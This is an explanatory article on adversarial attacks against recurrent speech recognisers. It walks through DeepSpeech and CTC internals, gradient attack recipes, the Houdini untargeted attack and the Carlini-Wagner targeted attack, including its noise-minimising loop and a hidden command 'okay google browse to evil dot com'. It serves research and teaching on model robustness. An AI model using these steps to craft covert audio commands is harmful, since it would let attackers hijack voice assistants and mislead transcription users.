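# Adversarial attacks on recurrent speech recognition models

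## How a recurrent recogniser turns sound into text, and what an attacker can change

Automatic speech recognition converts speech into text. Most early systems that used a single neural network for the whole task relied on recurrent networks, which process a recording step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps. An adversarial attack on such a system is a small, calculated change to the audio that makes the transcript wrong, or changes it to text the attacker chose, while a human listener still hears the original words. The most common target in the research literature is DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser from Mozilla. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made it transcribe recordings as sentences they had chosen.

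How much an attacker can do and how much noise it takes depend on how the recogniser turns sound into letters. Tracing one second of speech through DeepSpeech covers most of that process.

### From samples to frames

Audio recorded at 16 kHz contains 16,000 samples per second. Each sample is a 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767 that represents the air pressure at one instant. An attacker with access to the audio file can alter only these samples, and the recogniser computes every later quantity from them by fixed arithmetic.

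The recogniser first cuts the samples into frames. DeepSpeech starts a new frame every 20 milliseconds, or 320 samples, so a second of speech becomes 50 frames. According to *About MFCC window parameters*, a thread on Mozilla's developer forum, versions after 0.4.1 use 32-millisecond frames with this 20-millisecond step, so each frame shares 12 milliseconds with the next.

The software then measures the sound's energy at each pitch in each window. It pools the energies into bands that are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly as human hearing does, takes logarithms, and compresses the result into a short list of numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). DeepSpeech 0.6.1 keeps 26 of them per frame, according to the documentation of OpenVINO, a toolkit for running trained networks. This reduces the second of speech from 16,000 numbers to 1,300.

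At each step, the network receives the current frame, the nine before it and the nine after it. That is 19 frames of 26 numbers each, or 494 numbers, covering about 0.39 seconds of sound. Zeros replace the frames that are missing at the start and end of the recording.

### The recurrence

Mozilla modelled its system on one from the Chinese company Baidu. Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Speech*, describe five hidden layers. The first three treat each time step separately, the fourth is recurrent, and the fifth feeds an output layer that turns scores into probabilities. Carlini and Wagner compress all of this into one line:

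(sᵢ₊₁, yᵢ) = f(sᵢ, xᵢ), with s₀ = 0

Here xᵢ is frame i and sᵢ is the state, a list of numbers that holds the information retained from the frames before i. The function f returns a new state and an output yᵢ, which gives a probability for every token. Baidu's alphabet has 29 tokens: the 26 letters, the space, the apostrophe, and an extra symbol called the blank. One second of speech therefore becomes a table of 50 rows and 29 columns, in which each row sums to 1.

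Inside f, Baidu's recurrent layer computes

hₜ = g(W·uₜ + Wᵣ·hₜ₋₁ + b)

where uₜ is the third layer's result for step t, W and Wᵣ are matrices of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and g sets negative values to 0 and caps large ones at 20. The term with hₜ₋₁ is the whole of the memory. Mozilla replaced this plain layer with long short-term memory (LSTM), a design in which learned gates, each a factor between 0 and 1, control how much of the old state survives and how much of the new input enters.

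A network of this kind is one-directional, meaning that its state at step t depends only on the sound up to t. A two-directional network runs a second recurrence from the last frame back to the first and combines the two, so every row of the output table depends on the whole recording. This delays the output, because the backward pass cannot start until the speaker has finished. Baidu's network was two-directional, and so were Mozilla's early releases. Mozilla's *Streaming RNNs in TensorFlow* (2018) announced a one-directional replacement for release 0.2, which takes in 16 steps (320 milliseconds) at a time, outputs the probabilities, and saves its state for the next batch. Carlini and Wagner published before that change, so the network they attacked was two-directional, although their formula shows only the forward half. Mozilla's *DeepSpeech Model* documents that each step in the later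 version still takes in the nine following frames, about 180 milliseconds of sound, so even that version is not strictly one-directional.

One altered sample falls inside at most two windows, but each step also takes in the surrounding frames, so those two windows feed directly into up to 20 steps. The change can then reach every later step through the state, and every earlier one as well in a bidirectional network. An attacker therefore cannot change the output at frame 30 without affecting its neighbours, and the noise has to produce the intended output at all of these frames together. The attacker also has more places to put the noise, because sound before a word can alter how the network transcribes it. The architecture only makes this influence possible, so experiments are needed to determine how far it extends.

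### From a table of probabilities to a text

A speaker may hold one vowel for ten frames and say the next syllable in three, and training transcripts do not record which letter belongs to which frame. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) lets a network learn without this alignment. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) explains the method in full.

CTC assigns each frame one symbol, either a token or the blank. The resulting sequence is called an alignment. To turn an alignment into text, CTC merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks, so a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb". Without the blank, merging would remove every double letter, and "hello" would come out as "helo".

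The probability of one alignment is the product of its entries in the table. The probability of a text is the sum over every alignment that collapses to it:

P(text | audio) = Σ over alignments π of Π over frames i of yᵢ(πᵢ)

The loss, which training reduces, is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. It is 0 when the network gives the correct text a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

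A three-frame recording and an alphabet of two letters are enough to see it work. Suppose the network outputs these probabilities:

| | a | b | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Frame 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Frame 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Five alignments collapse to "ab":

| Alignment | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a, a, b | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.126 |
| a, b, b | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.126 |
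| a, b, blank | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.036 |
| a, blank, b | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.168 |
| blank, a, b | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.063 |

They add up to 0.519, so the loss for "ab" is −ln 0.519, or about 0.66. The remaining 0.481 is spread over eight other outputs, and the most likely are "b" (0.200) and "a" (0.141).

Listing every alignment is practical only for a few frames. A text of 50 letters with no double letters, spread over 100 frames, has nearly 10⁴⁰ alignments by Hannun's count. The practical method merges alignments that have reached the same point in the text. After frame 2 of the example, the alignments that can still produce "ab" fall into three groups: those that have just output an a (total probability 0.27), those that have output an a and then a blank (0.24), and those that have already reached the b (0.18). A b in frame 3 produces "ab" from all three groups, with probability 0.69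 × 0.7 = 0.483. A blank in frame 3 produces it only from the last group, with probability 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.036. The sum is again 0.519, but the amount of computation now grows with the number of frames times the length of the text.

The calculation consists of sums and products, so it has a gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if any one entry in the table rose slightly. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, replace the true transcript with a sentence of their choice, and use the gradient to adjust the sound.

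CTC also prevents any attack from producing a text with more tokens than the audio has frames. Each double letter needs one extra frame for the blank between the two letters. At 50 frames per second, the text can have at most 50 characters per second of audio.

The product in the formula assumes that, once the audio is fixed, the symbol picked for one frame does not affect the probabilities in another. Hannun gives the example of a speaker who says "triple A", which could also be transcribed as "AAA". If the first letter is an A, the next should almost certainly be an A too, but CTC cannot express that. The assumption applies only to the output symbols. Each row of the table still depends on the sound of many frames, through the context window and the state, so a CTC recogniser can be quite sensitive to earlier sound.

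The last step is to choose a text. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in each frame and collapses the result. In the example, it picks a, blank, b and returns "ab". This is fast, but it finds the most likely single alignment, which may not produce the most likely text. Suppose an attacker's noise changes frame 1 from (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and leaves the other two frames unchanged. Greedy decoding now picks blank, blank, b and returns "b". Summed over all alignments, "ab" still has a probability of 0.409, against 0.310 for "b", so a decoder that does the full sum would still return "ab".

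Beam search comes close to that full sum. It keeps a list of candidate texts, extends each of them at every frame, adds together the probabilities of all alignments that lead to the same candidate, and drops all but the best few. Hannun and colleagues typically kept between 1,000 and 8,000 candidates. They also added a language model, a separate table of which word sequences are common in English, and searched for the text c with the highest score

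Q(c) = log P(c | audio) + α·log P(c in the language model) + β·(number of words in c)

with α and β tuned on held-out data. The language model turned the network's raw "what is the weather like in bostin right now" into a sentence with "boston", and "arther n tickets for the game" into "are there any tickets for the game". It can repair an attacker's damage in the same way if the damage amounts to a misspelling. Against an attacker whose target is a perfectly ordinary sentence it offers much less, because such a sentence scores well with it too.

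### Recognisers that remember their own text

Two later designs drop CTC's assumption that the output symbols are independent. *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2012) introduced the first, the recurrent neural network transducer (RNN-T). One network processes the audio and gives a list of scores fₜ for each frame t. A second, recurrent network processes the text so far and gives a list of scores gᵤ after u tokens. The probability of symbol k at frame t is proportional to exp(fₜ(k) + gᵤ(k)), so every decision depends on both the audio and the preceding text. If the outcome is a blank, the recogniser moves on to the next frame. If it is a token, the recogniser adds it to the text, updates the text state and stays at the same frame, so one frame can produce several tokens. Removing the blanks then gives the final text, without any merging of repeats. Training again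 sums over all alignments. An RNN-T outputs text in step with the audio, and can do so live if its audio network does not use future frames, as Graves's two-directional network did. A wrong token changes the text state and so shifts the scores for later symbols, which gives an attacker a way to influence the output that CTC does not have.

The Listen, Attend and Spell (LAS) model, introduced by Chan, Jaitly and colleagues in their 2015 paper of the same name, processes the whole recording before writing any text, rather than producing output in step with the audio. Its "listener", a two-directional LSTM network, merges neighbouring steps in three successive layers, so that eight 10-millisecond frames become one step. Its "speller", another LSTM, then writes one character at a time. Before each character, it uses an operation called attention, which compares the speller's state with every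 step of the listener's output, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and blends the steps according to those weights. In a trained model, the weights typically concentrate on a few steps. The speller stops when it outputs an end marker, and the design does not ensure that attention has covered the whole recording by then. Each prediction also depends heavily on the characters already written, and Chan and colleagues noted that mistakes corrupt later predictions. To prepare the model for such mistakes, they fed it characters sampled from its own predictions 10% of the time during training, which lowered its word error rate on Google voice searches from 16.2% to 14.1%.

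In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) call the CTC and RNN-T decoders time-synchronous for this reason. They found LAS easier to mislead with one fixed noise than either CTC or RNN-T.

### Where recurrent layers are still in use

Transformers and Conformers have mostly replaced recurrent layers for processing audio in new recognisers, according to the survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025). A Transformer relates all frames to one another directly through attention, and a Conformer adds filters that pick up local patterns. Both can process the frames in parallel during training, whereas a recurrent layer must process them in order.

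Recurrence is still common on the text side. The same survey calls RNN-T a dominant architecture for commercial live transcription. The part of an RNN-T that tracks the text so far is usually an LSTM, according to *Exploring Cross-Utterance Speech Contexts for Conformer-Transducer Speech Recognition Systems* (2025). *Chunk-wise Attention Transducers for Fast and Accurate Streaming Speech-to-Text* (2026) describes new streaming models that also use a Conformer-type network for the sound and an LSTM for the text.

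*Accelerating Token-and-Duration Transducer ASR Inference* (Chatterjee, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a recogniser in commercial service, NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B. Its English version led the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public accuracy ranking, in June 2025. The recogniser's audio network has no recurrence and outputs one row per 80 milliseconds. A two-layer LSTM keeps track of the text. At each decision the model picks a token (from a vocabulary of 8,192 in the multilingual version) and a duration, which sets how many rows to move forward. The LSTM then receives the token unless it was a blank.

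The need for live recognition is one reason such designs remain in use. *Selective Lookahead for Attention-Based Streaming ASR* (2026) ranks LAS-type models as the hardest to run live, because their attention covers the whole recording. It describes CTC as naturally suited to live use and RNN-T as the basis for much of the recognition that runs on phones and other devices. *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* (2026) compared more than 50 configurations and identified a transducer, NVIDIA's Nemotron Speech Streaming, as the strongest candidate for real-time English recognition on a device.

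Mozilla has discontinued DeepSpeech, according to the front page of *Project DeepSpeech*, and archived the code on 19 June 2025, making it read-only. The page still links to the last release and its trained models, so researchers can still repeat the old attacks. Findings about frame-by-frame output apply to current systems more readily than findings about a recurrent memory for sound, because few new systems have one.

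### Kinds of attack

In every case the attacker adds a perturbation δ to a recording x and submits x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript is wrong, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular text. Carlini and Wagner count a targeted attack as a success only when the output matches that text exactly. They consider untargeted attacks on speech mostly uninteresting, since turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" does little for an adversary. Their reasoning is fair for spelling mistakes, but less so for an attacker who only wants to make a transcript useless.

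Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) defines the white-box setting as one where the attacker has the architecture and the trained weights, and can therefore compute gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker submits audio and observes the result, like an ordinary user. Some services return probabilities along with the text, while others return only the text. A black-box attacker may also have no access to the target model before the attack, and so have to prepare the noise on a different model. Attacks in both settings often assume that the altered file goes straight to the recogniser, as it does in Carlini and Wagner's work, with no loudspeaker, room or microphone to distort the noise.

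Most white-box attacks build on two generic recipes from image recognition. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to every sample of the recording, keeps only the signs, and moves every sample by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss for the true text y:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

A targeted attack computes the loss against the chosen text t and steps in the opposite direction to lower it. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass. But the gradient describes the loss only near x, and a step large enough to change a whole sentence may well go beyond that range.

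Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x + δ, y)), −ε, ε)

The projection step clips any sample that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range. Huynh and colleagues judge iterative methods of this kind stronger than the single-step method, with smaller perturbations and higher success rates.

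Recurrence can interfere with both recipes. The effect of an early sample on a late output passes through every state in between, so its gradient is a product with one factor for each step. If most of the factors are below 1, the product shrinks towards zero and the attacker can no longer tell which way to change the sample. Huynh and colleagues cite an early attack in which Gong and Poellabauer got round this problem by replacing the recurrent layers with convolutional ones. LSTM gates reduce the shrinkage, and later successful attacks on DeepSpeech show that it need not prevent an attack.

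### Measuring the noise and the damage

Attack papers commonly give the size of a perturbation as relative loudness, in decibels (dB). Carlini and Wagner calculate this as 20·log₁₀ of the largest sample in the perturbation minus 20·log₁₀ of the largest sample in the speech. If the speech peaks at 10,000 and the perturbation at 100, the relative loudness is −40 dB. Lower figures mean quieter perturbations, and halving the perturbation's amplitude lowers the figure by about 6 dB.

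The signal-to-noise ratio compares the average power of the speech with that of the noise over the whole recording, with the speech on top of the fraction, so a higher figure means less noise. The two measures can differ widely for the same file. Suppose the speech that peaks at 10,000 has a typical (root-mean-square) level of 1,000, as speech with pauses easily might, and the noise moves every sample by 100, as the fast gradient sign method does. The relative loudness is −40 dB, but the signal-to-noise ratio is 20 dB rather than 40. Figures from papers that use different measures therefore can't be compared without conversion. Neither measure accounts for how people hear, so a hiss counts the same during a pause as under a loud vowel, although a listener would notice it far sooner during the pause.

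For damage to the transcript the standard measure is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate (WER) is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words that separate the output from a reference text, divided by the number of words in the reference. If a speaker says "turn the light off" and the recogniser writes "turn delight of", two substitutions and one deletion over four words give a WER of 75%. The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters, which here gives 4 edits over 18 characters, or 22%, and better reflects how similar the two phrases sound. Insertions can push either rate above 100%. For example, transcribing "stop" as "please do not stop" gives a WER of 300%.

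How to interpret the WER depends on the reference transcript. An untargeted attack succeeds when the WER is high relative to what the speaker said, while a targeted attack succeeds when the WER is low relative to the attacker's chosen sentence. Lu and colleagues caution that, in the untargeted case, noise that introduces misspellings or scatters extra words through a transcript can push the WER very high even though a reader can still recover much of what the speaker said.

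## Making the transcript wrong: the Houdini attack of 2017

An attacker who only wants a bad transcript cannot use gradient methods to raise the word error rate directly. The rate depends on the decoded text, which a tiny change to the audio nearly always leaves unchanged, so the gradient is zero. When a letter does change, the rate jumps, and the gradient is undefined at the jump. The attacker has to increase a smoother quantity instead and hope that the errors rise with it.

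### The CTC loss as a stand-in

The obvious way to try to make the transcript wrong is to raise the loss used in training, here the CTC loss for the true text. Both the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent can do this.

However, an attack can raise the loss without raising the error rate much. In the three-frame example above, noise that cut the probability of "ab" from 0.519 to 0.409 raised the loss from 0.66 to 0.89, but a decoder that does the full sum still returned "ab". The loss measures only how improbable the exact true text has become, so an attacker who makes one word of a 20-word sentence nearly impossible can push the loss very high while the WER stays at 5%.

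Cisse, Adi and colleagues (2017) started from this mismatch in *Houdini*. They point out that nobody has shown the CTC loss to be consistent with the error rate, in the sense that raising the loss must eventually raise the error rate. An attacker can expect at most a strong correlation between the two. Methods for optimising an error rate directly already existed, but they need an extra, computationally intensive search at every step.

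### The Houdini loss

Let y be the true text and ŷ a wrong text, normally the recogniser's own current output. The network gives each text a score, g(x, y) and g(x, ŷ), for the audio x. The task loss ℓ(ŷ, y) is the quantity the attacker really cares about, here the WER of ŷ measured against y. The Houdini loss is

L = P(γ > d) · ℓ(ŷ, y), with d = g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ)

where γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. If the two texts have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is half the WER. If the wrong text leads by 2, the probability is 0.977 and the loss nearly equals the WER. It can never exceed the WER, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

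Unlike the WER, this loss has a simple gradient. The probability is the area under the bell curve to the right of d:

P(γ > d) = (1/√2π) ∫ e^(−v²/2) dv, from v = d to infinity

Raising d slightly removes a thin strip from the left edge of that area, and the height of the strip is (1/√2π)·e^(−d²/2). Since d rises with the score of the true text and falls with the score of the wrong one,

∂L/∂g(x, y) = −(1/√2π) · e^(−d²/2) · ℓ(ŷ, y)

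∂L/∂g(x, ŷ) = +(1/√2π) · e^(−d²/2) · ℓ(ŷ, y)

Backpropagation carries both values back through the network to give a gradient at the input. An attacker who changes the input along this gradient lowers the score of the true text and raises the score of the wrong text with equal weight.

### How CTC supplies the two scores

In a CTC recogniser, the score of a text comes from the total probability of all its alignments, which the forward-backward algorithm computes. The forward pass is the merging calculation shown earlier, and the backward pass does the same from the last frame to the first. Multiplying their results at a given frame and position, while counting that frame only once, gives the total probability of all alignments that pass through that point. The attacker therefore learns both the score and how much it depends on each symbol in each frame.

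The table shows frame 2 of the three-frame example when the true text is "ab", the wrong text is "b", and the score is the logarithm of a text's probability. A "push" is the direction in which the attack moves the network's raw output for a symbol, before the network converts it into a probability. The Houdini column omits a factor common to all its entries.

| Symbol | Network's probability | Share of "ab" through it | Share of "b" through it | Push from CTC ascent | Push from Houdini |
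|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.36 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.54 | −0.01 | +0.23 |
| blank | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.46 | +0.08 | +0.14 |

CTC ascent pushes only away from "ab", and in this frame it pushes weakly. Houdini also pushes towards a particular replacement.

The paper leaves open what exactly the "score" is, and a reviewer asked about this in the reviews that NIPS 2017 put online. If it is a log-probability, the exponential factor can become too small to use. Cisse and colleagues expect the two scores to be close, which would make the factor about 1. But they used the same wrong text, "Forty Two", for every recording, and the gap between its score and that of the spoken sentence could be very large. At d = 40, the factor is e^(−800), which a computer rounds to zero. A working implementation would have to rescale the factor or drop it.

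The fixed phrase also makes it doubtful that the word error rate (WER) contributed much. The phrase has a WER of 100% against any sentence of two or more words that contains neither "forty" nor "two". The task loss is therefore the same for almost every recording, and its size would not affect a sign-based step anyway. In this experiment, Houdini's advantage over plain CTC ascent probably came from pushing the transcript towards a second text, not from including the WER in the formula.

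### The experiment

The attack targeted a network modeled on Deep Speech 2, Baidu's successor to Deep Speech. The network takes a spectrogram, which records the energy at each frequency over time, in 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds. Two convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters over the spectrogram, feed seven bidirectional LSTM layers, followed by an output layer. On LibriSpeech, a collection of read English audiobooks, the network had a word error rate of 12% and a character error rate of 1.5% without a language model.

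Cisse and colleagues attacked all 2,620 recordings in LibriSpeech's clean test set with each loss, using four limits (ε) on how much any input value could change.

| Noise limit ε | WER, CTC ascent | WER, Houdini | CER, CTC ascent | CER, Houdini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% | 4% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% | 9.3% | 12% |

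At the smallest limit, Houdini caused 2.3 times the word error rate of CTC ascent. The ratio is larger after subtracting the recogniser's 12% error rate without an attack, because CTC ascent added only 8 percentage points and Houdini added 34.5. At the largest limit, the ratio before subtraction falls to 1.4.

The character error rates look too low. Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, ran four ordinary recognisers on the same 2,620 recordings and found WERs between 2 and 3.4 times the CERs. For Houdini the ratio is between 8 and 10. The low CERs also seem inconsistent with the sample transcript that Cisse and colleagues print, in which "a great saint saint francis xavier" becomes "i great sinkt shink t frimsuss avir", with about 13 character errors in 34 characters, or 38%. Either most of the damage elsewhere was much lighter, often a single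 letter or a misplaced space, or the character error rates were calculated differently. The comparison between the two losses should still hold, since the same calculation presumably produced both sets of figures.

Several later attacks still used the plain training loss. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) raised the CTC loss in repeated steps along the sign of the gradient. In Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, a benchmark of attacks on Deep Speech 2, untargeted projected gradient descent raised the WER from 10% to 46% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. This approach also works on current models without recurrent layers. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) used it to create adversarial audio on public models such as Whisper, with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB. On privately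 fine-tuned versions of the same models, that audio raised the average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%.

### What listeners and Google Voice made of the audio

To find out whether people could hear the noise, Cisse and colleagues ran an ABX test with about 100 listeners. Each listener heard the clean and altered versions of a clip, then heard one of them again and had to decide which it was. At least nine people judged each of 100 clips. Listeners were right 53.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and Cisse and colleagues concluded that the difference was not statistically significant.

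That conclusion is doubtful. The test produced at least 900 judgements, and if they were independent, a result this far from 50% would occur by chance only about once in 40 times. Judgements by the same listener are not fully independent, so the true odds are less clear, but some listeners may have heard a faint difference. One of the conference's reviewers heard buzzing in the sample files and suspected a poor conversion from spectrogram back to sound. The listening result also appears to be for the smallest noise limit, so it does not show that the noise behind the 96.1% error rate was inaudible.

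Cisse and colleagues used the same figure to compare Houdini with the probit loss, an older method that averages the task loss over many randomly disturbed copies of the network. With 20 copies at ε = 0.05, the probit loss caused more damage, with a CER of 5.97% compared with 4.50% for Houdini. But listeners could tell every probit clip from the original.

The altered clips also caused errors in Google Voice, which the attack had not used. Cisse and colleagues played the clips to an Android phone running the app. It transcribed one clean clip as "The bearing was graceful an animated" (the speaker had said "Her bearing") and the altered version as "Mary was grateful then admitted". In the other example, "silver candlesticks" became "furnace filter count six". This is weak evidence that the attack transfers, because the paper gives just two examples, no success rate and no comparison with random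 noise of the same strength. In *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) found that gradient-based audio attacks almost never transferred, even between two separately trained copies of one system.

### The failed targeted attacks

For a targeted attack, Cisse and colleagues replaced the wrong text with the chosen sentence and started each round from the previous round's altered recording. They aimed to turn "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" into "a green thank saint frenzier" and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". Another target ended in "soggy happiness", but the output ended in "have misser". Neither output matched its target, although both targets sounded much like the speech. When the target sounded very different from the speech, the transcript was wrong but did not necessarily resemble the target. Cisse and colleagues concluded that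 targeted attacks are much harder on speech recognisers than on vision systems.

The recogniser's frame-by-frame output explains part of the difference between untargeted and targeted attacks. An untargeted attack can cause errors at whichever frames are easiest to change, and any wrong letter adds to the error total. A targeted attack needs suitable symbols across the entire recording, and because the network is recurrent, a change that helps at one frame may do harm at another. But about six months later, Carlini and Wagner made a different recogniser transcribe arbitrary sentences. It also had bidirectional LSTM layers and CTC output, so the obstacle must have been largely the method of attack.

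### What should count as success

Abdullah and colleagues use the loosest rule for untargeted attacks, under which an attack succeeds if the recogniser outputs anything other than the correct text. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), a study of how to hide speech from commercial recognisers, has the same formal definition. The rule is easy to apply, but clean audio can also meet it. The recogniser in the Houdini experiment transcribed an unaltered "Xavier" as "zaviour", which would count as a successful attack. Comparing the output with the recogniser's transcript of the clean recording solves that problem, but a single misspelling still counts as a success.

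An average WER, as in the Houdini table, at least shows how much an attack adds to the ordinary errors, but it cannot distinguish an attack that ruins half the recordings from one that causes errors in half the words of each. It also gives a misspelled word the same weight as a missing one.

Neekhara and colleagues instead set a threshold for each recording, a character error rate above 50%, so that nobody can deduce the original text. This threshold excludes misspellings and needs no human judge. It would also change the verdict on Houdini, because if the average CER is 12%, at most 24% of the recordings, weighted by length, can lie above 50%, even though the WER at the same noise limit is 96.1%. However, the threshold also excludes small edits that change the meaning. Dropping "not" from "do not open the door" changes only 20% of the characters but reverses the instruction.

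The main argument for counting loss of meaning is that word error rate (WER) doesn't reliably measure it. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) proposes a sentence-level semantic error rate, the share of sentences that a language model judges to have lost their main intent or a key name. In one of its examples, several wrong filler words produce a high WER but leave the meaning intact, while in another a single wrong name ruins a sentence with a lower WER. The drawback is that the result depends on another model's judgement.

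Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, use a test that takes less work. They remove function words such as "the", reduce the remaining words to their dictionary forms, and require at least half of them to disappear. "Turn on the night" passes as a corruption of "turn on the light" because one of the two content words is gone. But the test also counts "Heiks" as the loss of "hikes", which a reader could easily recover, and it can ignore a lost "not", which standard lists of function words often include. The 98% success rate the researchers report counts every changed transcript, whether or not it passes this test.

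Evidence from readers favours the CER over the WER. Sharma and colleagues showed 119 people a correct text with two different machine transcripts, at least one of which contained errors, and asked which was better. When all the readers of a pair agreed, the transcript they chose had the lower CER in 86.28% of cases and the lower WER in 75.47%. The best measure of meaning matched readers' choices slightly more often than the CER, but the difference was not statistically significant. These transcripts contained the ordinary mistakes of working recognisers, so the ranking of the measures may not hold for the garbled output of an attack.

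The right standard also depends on what the attacker wants. Abdullah and colleagues describe telephone surveillance that turns millions of hours of calls into searchable text. To avoid an exact search for a name, a caller only needs the transcript to misspell it, which counts as a full word error in the WER. Hiding the content from a human reader requires destroying the meaning. At the smallest noise limit, Houdini reached a WER of 46.5% with a CER of only 4.5%, which would help a caller avoid the search far more than it would hide the content from a reader.

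## Forcing a chosen sentence: the Carlini and Wagner attack on DeepSpeech

A targeted attack succeeds only if the transcription matches the chosen sentence exactly. Both targeted Houdini attempts failed by this rule, even though their output sounded much like the target. Carlini and Wagner published recordings in which the chosen sentence is unrelated to the speech. In one, a speaker says "without the dataset the article is useless", and DeepSpeech transcribes this as "okay google browse to evil dot com".

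In the slides for a talk on the attack, Carlini and Wagner present it as a standard attack on an image classifier with one necessary change, the use of the CTC loss. They then admit that the attack needs several other details in practice, most of which follow from the recogniser's frame-by-frame output and the decoding step after it.

### Minimising the noise under a falling cap

The attacker would like to solve a simple problem: find the quietest perturbation δ for which the transcript of x + δ equals the target text t. Gradient descent cannot handle that condition directly, because the transcript changes in jumps. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a penalty:

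minimise dBₓ(δ) + c · ℓ(x + δ, t)

Here dBₓ(δ) is the relative loudness of the noise, ℓ is a loss that falls as the output approaches the target, and c sets the weight of the loss. Ideally, ℓ would reach zero exactly when the transcript matches the target. Such a loss is easy to write for an image classifier, which gives each label a single probability. The decoder makes this harder in speech recognition because it has to convert the probabilities into text.

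The CTC loss for the target text meets half of the requirement: at a loss of 0, the recogniser must output the target, but it can also output the target when the loss is well above 0. In the three-frame example, the recogniser returns "ab" while the loss for "ab" is still 0.66. An attack that keeps lowering the loss will therefore find noise that works, but it may add more than necessary.

Relative loudness causes trouble too, because it depends only on the largest sample in the perturbation. Gradient descent lowers that one sample, another becomes the largest, and the search can swing back and forth without settling. Carlini and Wagner therefore minimise the energy of the noise, which is the sum of its squared samples, and impose the loudness limit τ separately:

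minimise ‖δ‖² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

The attack then runs as a loop:

1. Set the cap τ high enough that a solution is easy to find.
2. Compute the gradient of the whole expression with respect to every sample of the recording, adjust all the samples, and clip any that exceed the cap or the 16-bit range.
3. When the transcript matches the target, save the recording, lower the cap and carry on from the current noise.
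4. Stop when no solution turns up under the latest cap.

Carlini and Wagner made the adjustments with Adam, an optimiser that scales each sample's step according to its recent gradients. They set the learning rate to 10, so each step moves a sample by at most about 10 units on the 16-bit scale, and allowed up to 5,000 steps.

The code that Carlini and Wagner maintain online shows one way to lower the cap, although according to its instructions it is not the version used for the paper's results. The cap starts at 2,000 units. The program checks the transcript every ten steps and multiplies the cap by 0.8 after each success, lowering it by 1.9 dB. If the noise already peaks below the cap, the reduction starts from the actual peak, which saves time. For speech that peaks at 10,000, the first cap is −14 dB, and nine reductions bring it to about −31 dB. A factor closer to 1 would give quieter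 noise but take longer.

### From the output table back to the samples

Each step of the loop requires the gradient for every sample, and each second of audio has 16,000 samples. Backpropagation computes all these gradients in one pass by working backward through the recogniser's calculation.

The pass starts at the output table. In *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (2006), Graves, Fernández and colleagues derived the error signal for each symbol in each frame as the network's probability for the symbol minus the share of the target's total probability that passes through that symbol in that frame. In the three-frame example, the target "bb" has only one alignment, b, blank, b, so every share is either 1 or 0. The error signal for b is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 in frame 1, 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 in frame 2, and 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 in frame 3. A negative value means raising the network's raw output for b in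 that frame would lower the loss.

Next comes the recurrent layer. Its state at frame t affects the loss along two routes, through the output at frame t and through the state at frame t + 1. For the plain recurrent layer described earlier, the rule is

dₜ = g′(aₜ) · (eₜ + Wᵣᵀ · dₜ₊₁)

where aₜ is the sum inside g, g′ is the slope of g at that point, eₜ is the error signal that arrives from the output at frame t, and Wᵣ again holds the recurrent weights. The calculation begins at the last frame, where dₜ₊₁ is zero, and works back to the first. An LSTM adds terms for its gates but follows the same pattern.

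Suppose the state is a single number that feeds only the output for b, with a slope of 1 and a recurrent weight of 0.5:

- Frame 3: d₃ = −0.3
- Frame 2: d₂ = 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 0.15
- Frame 1: d₁ = −0.9 + 0.5 × 0.15 = −0.825

Frame 2 alone gives a signal of 0.3, which is a clear reason to weaken whatever sound raises b there. But the effect of that sound carries over into frame 3, where b is the target symbol, so the combined signal is only half as strong.

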